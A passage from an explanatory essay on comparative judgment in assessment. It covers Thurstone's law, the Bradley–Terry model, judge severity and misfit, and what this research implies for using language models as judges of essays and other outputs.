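# Comparative judgment by people and what it shows about language model judges

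## Rating a piece of work and comparing it with another

Comparative judgment is a way to measure the quality of things that have no natural unit of quality, such as essays, paintings or legal memos. Judges look at two pieces of work at a time and decide which is better. After they have judged many different pairs, a statistical model places each piece on a single scale. The more familiar method is absolute rating, in which a judge looks at one piece of work and gives it a mark, grade or score. In *Comparative judgement for assessment*, Pollitt (2012) says that marking is little more than two centuries old and links its arrival to the growing number of university graduates during the industrial revolution.

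Developers of AI systems face the same choice between rating and comparison when they use one language model to assess the output of another. Many choose comparison and cite research on human judges as a reason.

### Marking one essay

Examiners call a piece of work they assess a "script". In *Let's stop marking exams*, Pollitt (2004) uses the word for anything a student submits as evidence of achievement, including drawings, constructed objects and video recordings. A judge is whoever assesses the script.

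AQA is one of England's school examination boards. Its *GCSE English Language* (2025) is a booklet of answers and commentaries for an examination that pupils take at about sixteen. In one writing task, candidates either describe a zoo or write the opening of a story about a human meeting an animal. The task is worth 40 marks, 24 for content and organisation and 16 for technical accuracy. Markers use a rubric, a written list of criteria or levels, which examination boards call a mark scheme.

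Suppose one pupil's story is clear throughout and engaging, with well-connected ideas, but falls short of "compelling", which the rubric reserves for the top level. That puts it in the upper part of Level 3 for content and organisation, worth 16 to 18 marks, and the marker gives it 16. The punctuation mostly works and the spelling is generally accurate, which puts it in Level 3 for technical accuracy, worth 9 to 12 marks, and the marker gives it 11. The story scores 27 out of 40.

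AQA's *Mark scheme* (2022), for an earlier sitting of the same paper, sets out how a marker should reach such a number. The marker first reads and annotates the answer, then starts at the lowest level and moves up until a description matches the answer. Finally, the marker chooses a mark within that level, where strength in one respect may make up for weakness in another.

The instructions also require markers to refer repeatedly to a set of example answers that the lead examiner has already marked. The marker decides whether the new answer is better than the example, worse, or of the same standard, and sets the mark accordingly. So ordinary marking already involves a good deal of comparison. Pollitt goes further and adopts the psychologist Donald Laming's view that "there is no absolute judgment". On this view, a marker who matches an essay to a verbal description is comparing it with some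 other essay, remembered or imagined, and different markers will have different essays in mind.

### Comparing the same essay

In comparative judgment, the story could be one of 100 scripts judged without a rubric. A judge sees it on a screen beside another script and answers one short question, such as "which is the better writing?" The judge gives no mark and usually gets no training. Some researchers give judges a full mark scheme, but the tutorial *Comparative Judgement for advancing research in applied linguistics* describes this as uncommon because it conflicts with the idea that judges should draw on their own expertise.

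A hundred scripts make 4,950 possible pairs, but judges need to compare only a small fraction of them. Jones and Davies (2023), in *Comparative judgement in education research*, give a common guideline of ten comparisons per script, which here means 1,000. Since every comparison uses two scripts, each script appears in about twenty. If 25 judges share the work equally, each makes 40 comparisons.

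The model estimates the quality of all the scripts together, because a simple count of wins would overrate a script that happened to be compared with weak ones. It gives each script a number, and the gap between two numbers gives the chance that one script would beat the other. In an example from Jones and Davies, a script at 1.65 has a 91 per cent chance of beating one at −0.72, but only a 53 per cent chance of beating one at 1.54.

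These numbers are relative. Bramley (2007) explains in *Paired comparison methods* that the scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so a value of 1.65 places a script above most of the others without showing whether any of them is good. To award grades, a board needs a link to an outside standard. Pollitt's solution was to include scripts from earlier years, whose standard the board already knows, in some of the pairs.

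Unlike a comparison, a rubric also records how a piece of work earned its mark. The pupil with 27 marks can see that 11 of a possible 16 came from technical accuracy, and a parent who disputes the mark can argue about a particular criterion. Someone who learns only that the story stands at 1.65 has no such detail. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), whose *JudgmentBench* dataset contains practising lawyers' assessments of legal documents by both procedures, give this as a reason to keep rubrics wherever people need to know what the assessor measured.

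### Severity, reliability and validity

Markers differ in severity, a constant tendency to mark lower or higher than other markers. Suppose most markers would give the story 27 and a rival story 25. A severe marker who takes three marks off everything would give them 24 and 22. If the severe marker gets the first story and an average marker gets the second, the better story scores 24 and the rival scores 25.

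This cannot happen in a direct comparison, because the severe judge thinks less of both stories by the same amount and still prefers the first. Bramley lists among the method's main attractions that the judge's personal standard cancels out, so nobody has to train judges to share one. Examination boards that mark in the ordinary way have to correct for severity differently. They could have two people mark every script, but Pollitt reports that English boards generally regarded this as too expensive.

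However, comparison cancels only constant differences between judges, such as how lenient or severe they are. A judge who prizes imagination and a judge who prizes correct spelling may still pick different winners from the same pair. Bramley therefore holds that the validity of the exercise depends on judges sharing, to some extent, an idea of what makes a script better. *Comparative Judgement for advancing research in applied linguistics* accepts disagreement more readily and even presents it as useful. In one study it describes, an average of twenty different judges saw each of 50 essays, so no single judge's taste counted for much and the scale could reflect more of what goes into good writing. These two positions are compatible if judges agree about most of what matters and differ on the rest. If they disagreed about nearly everything, the average of their choices would be hard to interpret.

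Reliability is the extent to which other judges or other judgments would produce the same scores, or the same order. Validity is the extent to which the scores reflect the quality they are meant to measure. Scores can be reliable without being valid. If tired judges all pick the longer story, a second panel with the same habit would produce almost exactly the same order, so the scores would be highly reliable, but they would measure length. Yang and colleagues warn that high agreement, under a rubric or in pairs, may mean only that judges have converged on surface cues that are loosely connected to quality.

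Pollitt saw a similar fault in conventional marking. He argued that examination boards concentrate on reliability because it is cheap to estimate, while validity is difficult and expensive to estimate. A large examination may have several hundred markers. To make them agree, boards break the paper into small questions with predictable answers, and question writers give up questions they would rather have asked. Pollitt argued largely from experience, and his paper offers only brief support from observations of examiners. His argument explains why he thought that changing how examiners judge could improve examinations as well as make results more consistent.

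### From weights to examination scripts

The method began in psychophysics, the branch of psychology that studies how sensations relate to physical quantities. Experimenters asked people which of two objects was heavier, or which of two sounds was louder, and looked for the smallest difference people could detect. They could check the answers against a balance or a meter.

Louis Leon Thurstone, an American psychologist, saw that the same procedure could produce a scale where no measuring instrument exists. In articles published between 1925 and 1935, he developed a theory for measuring such things as the seriousness of crimes, attitudes towards gambling and the excellence of handwriting. The theory centred on his 1927 law of comparative judgment, which connects how often one object beats another with the distance between them on a psychological scale. According to Bramley, Thurstone usually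 had more than 200 judges, and they could judge quickly because they did not have to read long texts such as three-page essays.

Education adopted paired comparison late. *Rank ordering and paired comparisons*, an article on the method's use at the examination body Cambridge Assessment, points to a 1993 study in language testing by Alastair Pollitt and N. Murray. The method was next used in countries with competing examination boards, to check whether an A from one board is as hard to earn as an A in the same subject from another. Boards had previously asked examiners to keep their own board's standard in mind and decide whether another board's scripts were above, below or at that standard. This works only if the examiners share the same idea of the standard. Paired comparison doesn't require a shared standard, and it became the preferred way to compare boards, starting with the first studies,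 which appeared in a 1997 report. In a typical study, ten to twenty senior examiners met for two days and compared pairs of scripts.

These studies compared the boards with one another and did not grade pupils. In a paper given at a 2004 conference in Philadelphia, Pollitt proposed that pupils be graded by comparison too. He argued that an examination is meant to put performances in order of quality and attach a constant standard to that order. Adding up many small marks is only one way to do this, he said, and there is no particular reason to expect the sum to match an expert's view of the whole. He could point to more than ten years of comparability work in subjects from French to chemistry. Some of the examiners had begun with grave doubts about judging whole scripts, but nearly all of them had produced satisfactory results.

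Pollitt estimated that the money boards spent on marking would pay for only about ten comparisons per script, while a safe scale needed about 25. Scanned scripts would let boards send pairs to judges anywhere, and a computer could use early results to choose the most informative pairs, an approach now called adaptive comparative judgment. He thought this might bring the number needed below twenty, but that was still more than boards could afford. To fill the gap, he suggested adding teachers' rankings of their own pupils or ratings from automatic marking programs, so the original proposal already included the idea of combining machine ratings with human comparisons.

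Exam boards such as AQA still use marking, but some schools and researchers use comparative judgment, sometimes on a large scale. *Comparative Judgement for advancing research in applied linguistics* describes one project that linked separate exercises in about 85 schools to place more than 50,000 pieces of work on a single scale.

### Language models as judges

A language model judge is a language model prompted to score outputs or choose between them. The outputs are often other models' answers, but they can also be pupils' essays. To get a score, a developer gives the model the task, one answer and usually some criteria, and asks for a number, say from 1 to 10. To get a choice, the developer includes two answers and asks which is better. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) calls these requests direct scoring and pairwise comparison. They correspond to the marker's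 task and the comparative judge's task, and the same model can do either. In Yang and colleagues' study, for instance, GPT-5.4 both scored the legal documents against rubrics and compared them in pairs, as the lawyers had.

Language models are attractive as judges because they can make so many judgments. One full run of the tests in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* uses 650 questions with six answers each. The model judges all fifteen pairs of answers to each question in both orders, for a total of 19,500 judgments. Few research groups could pay people to do that once, let alone repeat it for every new model. Using both orders guards against position bias, a tendency to choose an item because of where it appears in the pair. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) lists position bias and the rapid growth in the number of pairs as drawbacks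 of comparing pairs. It also lists an advantage, which is that each answer gives the judge something to measure the other by.

That advantage sounds much like the case for human comparison, and many papers explicitly connect the two. *QuRating* (2024), which uses a language model's choices to select text for training other models, cites Thurstone and Pollitt for the claim that pairwise judgments make judges more consistent with themselves and with one another. Yang and colleagues cite the same two authors on the strengths of comparison, as does *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026), which is about estimating how hard medical examination questions are. The first two papers also report their own tests as evidence.

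The papers differ on what Thurstone contributed. According to *Comparative Separation* (2026), a paper on testing software for fairness, his law "established" that people judge more reliably when they compare pairs than when they rate items directly. Yang and colleagues call the same idea an observation of Thurstone's. Jones and Davies, who write for education researchers, call it the assumption underlying the method. "Assumption" seems the safest of the three words, because an equation that turns choices into a scale does not by itself show that choices are better evidence than marks. Showing that takes a trial in which people both compare and mark the work.

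A second gap between the citation and its use is the number of judges. The educational evidence comes from groups of people, and the method exists partly because those people differ. *Who can we trust?* (2026) observes that work with language models typically relies on a single model as judge. A thousand judgments from one model resemble those of one examiner working alone. If that examiner is severe, the severity affects every script equally and does not change the order, so comparison has no differences in severity to remove. If the examiner favours long answers, no other examiners' judgments can offset that preference.

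Do people compare work more reliably than they rate it, and if so, how many of the reasons still apply when one language model replaces the panel?

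## Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

Thurstone's law, published in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), is an equation that converts how often judges choose one thing over another into a distance between the two. Schools and examination boards use a simplified version with a slightly different curve. Each simplification is an assumption about the judges or the scripts they compare.

### From impressions to choices

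People do not always give the same answer when they compare the same two things more than once. To explain this, Thurstone proposed that a thing makes a somewhat different impression each time someone looks at it. He called the impression a "discriminal process" and deliberately left the term vague, because the theory works the same way whether the process is mental or physiological. A thing's position on the scale is its most common impression. Thurstone called the standard deviation of its impressions the "discriminal dispersion". *Psychophysical Analysis*, an earlier article of his from 1927, gives the example of a beautiful but unusual handwriting, which would have a larger dispersion than an ordinary one because it is harder to judge.

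A judge who compares two scripts forms an impression of each and chooses the one that made the stronger impression. The better script usually wins, but it loses when it happens to make a poor impression and the other makes a good one.

The earlier article also contains the derivation. Take the impression of script 1 and subtract the impression of script 2. Over many judgments this difference varies around an average, which is the gap between the two scripts on the scale. If the impressions of each script follow a normal distribution, the difference does too. Script 1 wins whenever the difference is above zero, so its percentage of wins equals the area of the normal curve above zero. That area depends only on how many standard deviations the average lies above zero, and anyone can look the number up in a table of the normal curve. A script that wins 50 per cent of the time is level with its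 rival, one that wins 69 per cent is 0.50 standard deviations ahead, and one that wins 84 per cent is 0.99 ahead. Multiplying this number by the size of the standard deviation gives the gap:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

- S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two scripts on the scale.
- x₁₂ is the number from the table, which statisticians call the normal deviate. It is negative if script 1 wins less than half the time.
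- σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads of the two scripts' impressions.
- r is the correlation between the two impressions in the same judgment. If whatever raises one impression tends to raise the other, r is positive and the difference between them varies less.

For a single judge, Thurstone treated the normal curve as a definition rather than an assumption. Nobody can observe impressions directly, so he spaced the scale in whatever way made them normal, and he wrote that the scale "is at best an artificial construct". The definition can still be tested, because the distance between two scripts should be the same whichever third script the judge compares them with. If it isn't, the normal curve is the wrong one. *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, another of his 1927 articles, stresses this requirement. He reported that the distributions in most of his experiments were reasonably close to normal, though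 some were not.

The derivation also assumes that the judge always picks a winner and that any difference in impressions, however small, decides the choice. Thurstone thought this was slightly wrong for very small differences but ignored the error.

### The five cases

The full equation is unusable as it stands. Each pair of scripts supplies one equation but could also have its own value of r, so there are always more unknowns than equations. Thurstone therefore described five cases, each with more assumptions than the one before.

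| Case | What it adds | S₁ − S₂ equals |
|---|---|---|
| I | One judge compares each pair many times; r is the same for all pairs | x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂) |
| II | Many judges compare each pair once; impressions are normal across the group | the same |
| III | r is zero | x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂²) |
| IV | The spreads differ only a little | 0.707 · x₁₂ · (σ₁ + σ₂) |
| V | All the spreads are equal | 1.414 · x₁₂ · σ |

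Case I suits laboratory experiments in which one person can lift the same two weights several hundred times, but it works poorly for essays because a judge who rereads a pair will remember which essay they chose. It needs at least five objects, which give ten equations for nine unknowns.

Case II replaces one judge's repeated comparisons with comparisons by many judges, so 69 per cent is the share of judges who prefer a script rather than how often one judge prefers it. The normal curve, which is a matter of definition in Case I, becomes an assumption about the group. Thurstone considered this assumption safe for practical purposes unless prejudices for or against particular features split the group. If half the judges love an experimental story and half hate it, hardly any of them would place it near its average position. Asking a language model the same question many times is closer to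 Case I, because the percentages measure how much one judge's answers vary, not how much different readers disagree.

In Case III, Thurstone had to argue that r is near zero, and he saw two opposing influences on it. A judge in a generous mood thinks better of both scripts, which makes r positive, but an unusually fine script can make its neighbour look worse, which makes r negative. He expected this contrast to be slight for complicated things such as handwriting specimens.

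Case IV exists mainly because it made the arithmetic manageable by hand. Thurstone predicted that it would be the most useful of the five cases. But as Bramley observes, he seems to have used Case V most often himself, and the later studies comparing examination boards usually used it too.

### Case V and three essays

In Case V the standard deviation of the difference is the same for every pair, so it can serve as the unit of the scale. The equation then reduces to S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂, and the table of the normal curve gives the distance directly.

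Suppose judges prefer essay A to essay B 69 per cent of the time and essay B to essay C 84 per cent of the time. On the scale, A is then 0.50 above B and B is 0.99 above C, which puts A 1.49 above C. A should therefore beat C about 93 per cent of the time, although no judge has compared them. Such predictions allow an exercise with 100 scripts to skip most of the 4,950 possible pairs. Judges can also check the model by comparing A with C directly. If A won only 75 per cent of the time, no three positions on the scale could account for all three results.

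Case V can also produce errors that are harder to notice. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927), Thurstone imagined three handwriting specimens, each better than the last and each with a spread of judgments 1.5 times as large as the last. Judges would prefer the second to the first 71 per cent of the time, and the third to the second equally often. The gap in quality between the second and third is 1.5 times the gap between the first and second, but Case V would make the two gaps equal because it doesn't account for the greater disagreement about the third specimen.

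The same thing could happen with the three essays. Suppose C is an odd piece of writing whose spread is twice that of A or B. The 84 per cent for B over C then implies a gap of 1.57, where Case V gives 0.99. A would beat C about 90 per cent of the time, close to the 93 per cent that Case V predicts, so someone who checked only the percentages could easily miss that Case V had put C in the wrong place.

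Thurstone doubted that specimens of English composition were alike enough to have equal spreads. He recommended Case V for "rather coarse scaling" and wrote that its assumption of equal spreads "should not be made without experimental test". In the test he proposed, the researcher chooses two scripts as standards, compares every other script with both, and plots one set of normal deviates against the other. If the points fall on a straight line, the assumption of a normal curve holds, and if the line also has a slope of one, the spreads are equal. *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* (1932) added a criterion for choosing between Case III and Case V.

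These tests are more informative than a general measure of fit. Revelle, in the documentation for a program that fits Case V, reports an almost perfect fit to 100 random orderings. In random orderings, each item wins about half its comparisons with every other item, and the model can reproduce that by putting all the items at nearly the same point.

Computers have made the less restrictive cases easier to use. *Identification and Small Sample Estimation of Thurstone's Unrestricted Model for Paired Comparisons* (Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández, 2007) shows how to estimate a version in which both spreads and correlations can vary. The model still needs a constraint because comparisons reveal only differences between impressions, and the one used in the paper is not the only option. Estimating such a model also takes a lot of data. In most comparative judgment exercises, judges never see the majority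 of pairs, so researchers cannot make even Thurstone's plot.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Most comparative judgment today uses the Bradley–Terry model, which replaces the normal curve with a very similar one, the logistic curve. The chance that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = e^(S_A) / (e^(S_A) + e^(S_B))

where e is the base of natural logarithms. The equation has a simpler form in terms of odds, the ratio of wins to losses. The natural logarithm of the odds that A beats B equals S_A − S_B. The unit of this scale is the logit.

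In the example, A beats B 69 times for every 31 losses. The log odds are 0.80, so A is 0.80 logits above B. The 84 per cent for B over C gives 1.66 logits. A is therefore 2.46 logits above C, which corresponds to a win rate of about 92 per cent, compared with 93 per cent under Case V. The distances are larger numbers than in Case V only because the logit is a smaller unit.

*Parameter estimation in Comparative Judgement* (2024) traces the Bradley-Terry model to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo and to the 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry that gave it its name. Bradley and Terry did not need Thurstone's account of fluctuating impressions, so people can use their model without accepting his account. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) treats the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models as members of one statistical family that differ only in the curve.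 People usually choose the logistic curve for convenience. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) points out that it has a simple formula, which the area under a normal curve lacks, and that the two models give nearly identical estimates. The same approach is also used well beyond schools, and *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) calls it central to the evaluation of language models.

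Real scripts rarely provide a percentage to convert, because judges never compare most pairs and compare many of the others only once. The program therefore has to estimate all the positions together. *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) describes how this works in a study where 23 teachers and examiners compared 564 geography essays. The program starts with provisional positions and uses them to predict each script's chance of winning each of its comparisons. The sum of those chances is the script's expected number of wins. For example, a script with a 60 per cent chance against each of ten opponents should have six wins. If it actually won eight, the program moves it up. The program repeats this for all the scripts until predicted and actual wins agree.

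The procedure uses only the total number of wins from a script's results. It also needs a record of which opponents the script met, but not of which ones it beat. According to *Parameter estimation in Comparative Judgement*, no other model has this property.

### Andrich and the judge's severity

The Bradley–Terry model also resembles the Rasch model, which educational researchers already used for tests. In the Rasch model, a person's chance of answering a question correctly depends only on the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. In a comparison, one script takes the place of the person and the other takes the place of the question. Andrich, in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling* (1978), showed that Case V takes the same form as the Rasch model when the logistic curve replaces the normal one. Andrich noted that the two curves always differ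 by less than 0.01 once the unit is adjusted.

His paper also gives the algebra behind the claim that comparison removes severity. Write T for a judge's severity, and let the judge's impression of each script be its position, minus T, plus a random error:

impression of A = S_A − T + error_A

impression of B = S_B − T + error_B

Subtract one from the other and T disappears:

impression of A − impression of B = S_A − S_B + (error_A − error_B)

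Nobody has to measure T or assume how severity varies across the panel. Andrich connected this with Thurstone's remark about generous moods. A mood that lifts both impressions is a change in T, and it would produce a positive r only if T were still in the equation. Removing T gives a better reason to set r to zero than the hope that the effects of mood and contrast will balance. Andrich was surprised that Thurstone, who described the effect so well, had never given it its own term.

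A particular liking that one judge has for one item does not drop out, and Andrich treated it separately from severity.

Andrich showed, by looking at people who respond differently to two items, that the Rasch model also removes T when people respond to one item at a time. Comparison removes T by design, whereas single responses require a statistical calculation. The theory therefore gives only limited support for comparing over rating, since comparisons are free of severity without any correction, but ratings may also be free of it after one. The theory doesn't show whether judges make fewer random errors when they compare, because its equations take those errors as given. Thurstone's 1927 paper reports no experiment on the question.

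### What the scale cannot show

The scale's zero is arbitrary because only differences enter the equations. In the example, zero is at C, and A's value of 1.49 is about one and a half times B's value of 0.99. That ratio depends on where zero is placed, so it doesn't mean that A is one and a half times as good as B. Thurstone denied that one quality on such a scale could be two or three times as good as another.

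The scale also has no point that means "good enough". Bramley regarded the lack of a link to an outside standard as the most serious practical problem in the studies that compared examination boards. The studies could show that one board's scripts were higher on the scale than another's, but their designs did not connect the scale to the boards' marks, so nobody could tell whether a difference was large enough to justify moving a grade boundary.

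The unit can also be misleading, because it depends on how consistent the judges are. Thurstone suggested that practice reduces the spread of impressions without changing their average. If practice cut every spread in half, A would beat B 84 per cent of the time instead of 69. The fitted gap would double, even though the essays seemed no further apart. Distances from two panels are therefore not directly comparable unless something links the scales.

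### What the model assumes about scripts and judges

Besides equal spreads, Case V and the Bradley–Terry model require the scripts to differ along a single dimension. Thurstone (1929), in *The Measurement of Psychological Value*, wrote that a measurement describes only one attribute of an object, just as counting a table's legs does not completely describe the table. "Better writing" is one attribute only if judges weigh its parts in much the same way. Suppose most judges prefer A to B for its spelling, B to C for its structure, and C to A for its imagination. Three points on a line cannot represent those preferences. Whitehouse and Pollitt consider it an advantage that the model fails to produce a scale when judges disagree about what "good" means.

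The judgments must also be independent, meaning that one choice does not influence another. Bramley thought this implausible for examination scripts, which judges are likely to remember. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) raises the same doubt about any study in which the same people make all the comparisons. Whitehouse and Pollitt's judges each made about 153 comparisons, so they looked at essays about 306 times, but they saw only 186 different essays. Some of this repetition was deliberate, because after the first three rounds the software kept one essay from each pair for the next. Judges had therefore often just formed an opinion of one of the two essays. If opinions carry over, 153 judgments contain less information than 153 independent ones, and the program's margins of error, which are calculated as if the judgments were independent, will be too narrow.

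The method also requires that choices vary when scripts are close. If every judge prefers A to B every time, the normal deviate is infinite, so the result shows that A is better but not by how much. A single judge who never wavered would produce an order without distances, as would a language model that always repeats its answer. When percentages are near 100, a few judgments can change the estimated gap a lot. With 100 judgments, a change from 97 wins to 99 widens the gap by 0.45, while a change from 53 to 55 widens it by only 0.05. Thurstone therefore gave lopsided results less weight. Whitehouse and Pollitt's program handled scripts that had won or lost every comparison by adding two imaginary essays, one that always won and one that always lost.

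The equations have no term for order, so they hold only if the judge's choice does not depend on which script is shown first or on the left. Showing each pair both ways round stops position bias from favouring particular scripts, but the individual judgments are still biased. If a judge always chose the script on the left, every script would win half its comparisons, and the model would give them all the same position on the scale.

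### Finding judges and scripts that do not fit

Once the program has estimated the positions, it can check each judgment against them. The difference between what happened and the chance the model gave it is called a residual. Statisticians divide the residual by its standard deviation, so that less likely choices count for more. In the three-essay example, the Bradley–Terry model gives B a 31 per cent chance against A, so a judge who chooses B produces a standardised residual of 1.5. Choosing C over A, which had only an 8 per cent chance, produces one of 3.4. Whitehouse and Pollitt looked for values above 2, which correspond to choices with less than a 20 per cent chance under the model. They found 61 among 3,519 judgments, or 1.7 per cent. In the examination board studies that Bramley reviewed, the figure was usually below 5 per cent.

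One odd choice proves little about a judge, since the model predicts that some will occur. A misfit statistic therefore combines all of a judge's residuals. Whitehouse and Pollitt squared the standardised residuals and averaged them, giving more weight to comparisons between scripts of similar quality. A value of 1 means the judge's choices vary as much as the model predicts. A value above 1 means the judge departs from the consensus more than predicted, and a value below 1 means the judge follows it more closely than predicted. The same calculation over all the judgments of each script identifies scripts that judges disagree about.

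The average misfit for the 23 judges was 0.78. One judge was more than two standard deviations above the average, and a stricter cut-off of one standard deviation added three more. Three of these four had no relevant examining experience. Judges who taught only younger pupils, at GCSE level, had the highest misfit on average, but there were only two of them, too few to support a rule about who should judge. Judges who took longer also tended to fit worse. The slowest judge fitted well, however, and was an experienced examiner who was using the exercise to critique the assessment objectives. Twenty of the 564 essays exceeded the cut-off for scripts, and the study did not establish what they had in common.

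Whitehouse and Pollitt suggest that an examination board could give a misfitting judge feedback, remove the judge, or have other people repeat the judgments. All three responses treat the consensus as correct, but it comes from the same panel, so a judge who sees a merit that the others miss gets a high misfit figure, just as a careless judge does. A habit that all the judges share, such as favouring long essays, produces no misfit, because the estimated positions already include it. The cut-offs also came from the panel's own average and spread, so even a very good panel could have a judge above a cut-off. If a single teacher or language model makes all the comparisons, misfit shows only where that judge's choices are inconsistent with one another.

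## Laboratory and statistical reasons why comparing might beat rating

Advocates of comparative judgment expect it to beat rating for three separate reasons, which they often treat as one. People may perceive the difference between two things more accurately than the size of either. Comparison cancels differences in how severely judges mark. And if comparing is quicker than marking, the same budget pays for more judgments. Any of these could be true while the others are false. Thurstone's law doesn't show which are true, because it only models comparisons.

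### Telling two tones apart and naming one

Jones and Davies illustrate the claim about perception with weights. People's estimates of one object's weight vary, but people agree about which of two objects is heavier. AQA's *Comparative Judgement* (2023), an article by the examination board's policy team, uses people's heights in the same way. Both examples are slightly unfair to rating, because someone who overestimates every height by five centimetres still ranks people correctly.

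Experiments on "absolute identification" provide better evidence. The experimenter numbers a set of tones or lines, presents them one at a time in random order, and asks for the number of each. Participants usually learn the right answer after every attempt. The psychologist George Miller reviewed the early experiments in 1956. In one of them, listeners never confused two or three tones of different pitch but made frequent errors with five or more. Their answers never conveyed more than about 2.5 bits of information, however many tones the experimenter added. One bit is enough to identify one of two equally likely options and two bits one of four, so 2.5 bits corresponds to naming about six tones without error. Miller's average across the senses was 2.6 bits, or between six and seven levels.

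Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005), in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, list measured limits on identifying a stimulus, from 1.5 bits for the strength of a smell to 4.5 bits for the angle of a line. Poor hearing or eyesight does not explain such low limits. In one experiment, participants could tell two neighbouring stimuli apart almost perfectly when the set contained only those two, but did much worse when the same two belonged to a larger set. Another team doubled the step between neighbouring tones, from 3.7 to 7.6 per cent in frequency, and performance barely changed. The contrast between telling stimuli apart and naming them is the best laboratory support for the claim that people judge differences better than magnitudes.

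Participants also respond as if the current tone were closer to the previous one than it really is, and slightly further from the tones before that. If markers do something similar, a script's mark depends partly on the scripts marked before it. But comparing may not remove this effect, because the pull towards the previous item also appears when people judge relative intensity, as Stewart and colleagues note.

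### Whether all judgment is relative

Pollitt followed the psychologist Donald Laming in denying that absolute judgment exists. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022) point out in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* that Laming also called people's comparisons "little better than ordinal", meaning that people can say which of two things is greater but hardly by how much. Advocates seldom repeat this qualification. Laming also thought that people with no objective basis for a comparison were open to the slightest suggestion, and he wanted examinations restricted to questions that markers could mark objectively. It is therefore odd to cite him in support of replacing essay marks with overall impressions.

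Stewart and colleagues built a model in which judgment is relative. A listener remembers the last tone and its correct number, estimates how far the new tone is from it, and adds that distance to the number. If the last tone was number 4 and the new one seems two steps higher, the listener answers 6. The model requires no lasting memory of how any tone sounds. Earlier differences between tones distort each new estimate, so the model reproduces the effects of previous tones.

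If markers work like this, a mark is already a comparison with whichever script the marker read last. Comparative judgment would then improve on marking by choosing the second script deliberately and showing it on the screen. If people instead compare each item with examples stored in long-term memory, an experienced examiner might have a steady standard that a student in an hour-long experiment has no time to build.

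Psychologists have not settled which account is right. Brown, Marley and Lacouture objected in *Is absolute identification always relative?* (2007) that people do better after a large jump between stimuli, which the model could predict only by fitting other results less well. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that the model, when fitted to individual trials, predicts the improvement but underestimates it. Stewart and Matthews later accepted in *Relative Judgment and Knowledge of the Category Structure* that people need some long-term knowledge when the stimuli are unevenly spaced, as essays surely are.

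Guest, Adelman and Kent tested the model's central step directly in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*. Twenty-two students named eight lines between about 2 and 6 centimetres long, and also matched a line in the middle of the screen to one of eight arranged around it. Errors in the two tasks followed a similar pattern, with lines of intermediate length hardest. In a second experiment, participants reported how many steps separated each line from the one before. They did this poorly, and their errors followed a different pattern, which is hard to reconcile with a model in which people name lines by judging steps. Guest and colleagues concluded that people probably compare each line with remembered examples, though they described the question as still contentious. The students in the first experiment matched lines more accurately than they named them, so having the alternatives in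 view did help, but they still made many errors.

Unlike essays, the tones and lines in these experiments differed in only one respect, took a moment to perceive, and had correct answers. Miller's review suggests that the number of respects matters. When experimenters varied six properties of a tone at once, listeners' answers conveyed 7.2 bits, equivalent to about 150 categories, so his limit of six or seven levels may not apply to essay marks. Two essays may also be harder to compare than two tones. Kelly and colleagues cite Bramley's worry that judges cannot take in two long scripts at once. A judge who has to remember the first script while reading the second might fall back on an internal standard, which comparison was supposed to make unnecessary.

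### How much severity matters

The claim about severity needs only arithmetic. Suppose markers' severity has a standard deviation of 3 marks, and each mark also contains random error with a standard deviation of 4. Independent errors combine by adding their squares. If different markers mark two scripts, the difference between the marks contains two severities and two random errors, so its standard deviation is

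√(3² + 3² + 4² + 4²) = √50 = 7.1

If one person judges both scripts, the severity is the same for each and drops out:

√(4² + 4²) = √32 = 5.7

When one script is really 5 marks better than another, two different markers would put it ahead about 76 per cent of the time and a single judge about 81 per cent.

The gain comes from having the same person judge both scripts, so it also occurs when one marker scores both. A board can also recover most of it by adjusting the marks. Suppose each marker receives 50 scripts at random, and the scripts' true quality has a standard deviation of 6 marks. Luck in the allocation and random error will shift a marker's average by only about 1 mark, so most of any larger shift is due to the marker's severity. Subtracting each marker's average reduces the 7.1 almost to 5.7. Comparison achieves the same result without random allocation or large batches, but a board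 that already has both gains little from it.

The calculation assumes that random error is 4 whether people compare or rate. If people perceive differences better than magnitudes, the error in a comparison should be smaller.

### What a choice is worth

A choice also discards information, because it doesn't record whether the winner was better by one mark or by ten. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) examines this trade-off. The paper starts from the fact that two scores can be turned into a choice by seeing which is higher, but a choice can't be turned back into two scores. Scores should therefore contain at least as much information as choices, unless people make less noisy judgments when they choose than when they score.

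The severity example shows that comparing and rating can be about equally precise. When two scripts are nearly equal in quality, recording only the winner keeps about 64 per cent (2/π) of the information in the full difference. The full difference has a variance of 32, so a choice is as informative as a measured difference with a variance of 32 ÷ 0.64, or 50. But each choice involves two scripts, so for the same number of judgments, a script appears in twice as many choices as it would receive marks. This halves the effective variance to 25, the same as that of one uncorrected mark (3² + 4²).

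One choice therefore gives about as much information as one mark here, although the judge has to read two scripts to make it. If the board corrects for severity, the variance of a mark falls to about 16 and marking becomes more informative. If judges make smaller random errors when they compare, comparison can be more informative. Choices between scripts of very different quality give less information because their outcome is predictable.

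Shah and colleagues state the condition more generally. They treat a score as an item's true value plus normal noise with standard deviation σ_c, and a choice as in Thurstone's Case V, with noise of standard deviation σ in the difference. They then compare the "minimax" error of each procedure, meaning the error of the best possible estimation method in the worst case. With n judgments of d items, both errors are proportional to d/n, so collecting more judgments does not change which procedure is better. According to Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, comparing has the lower error when

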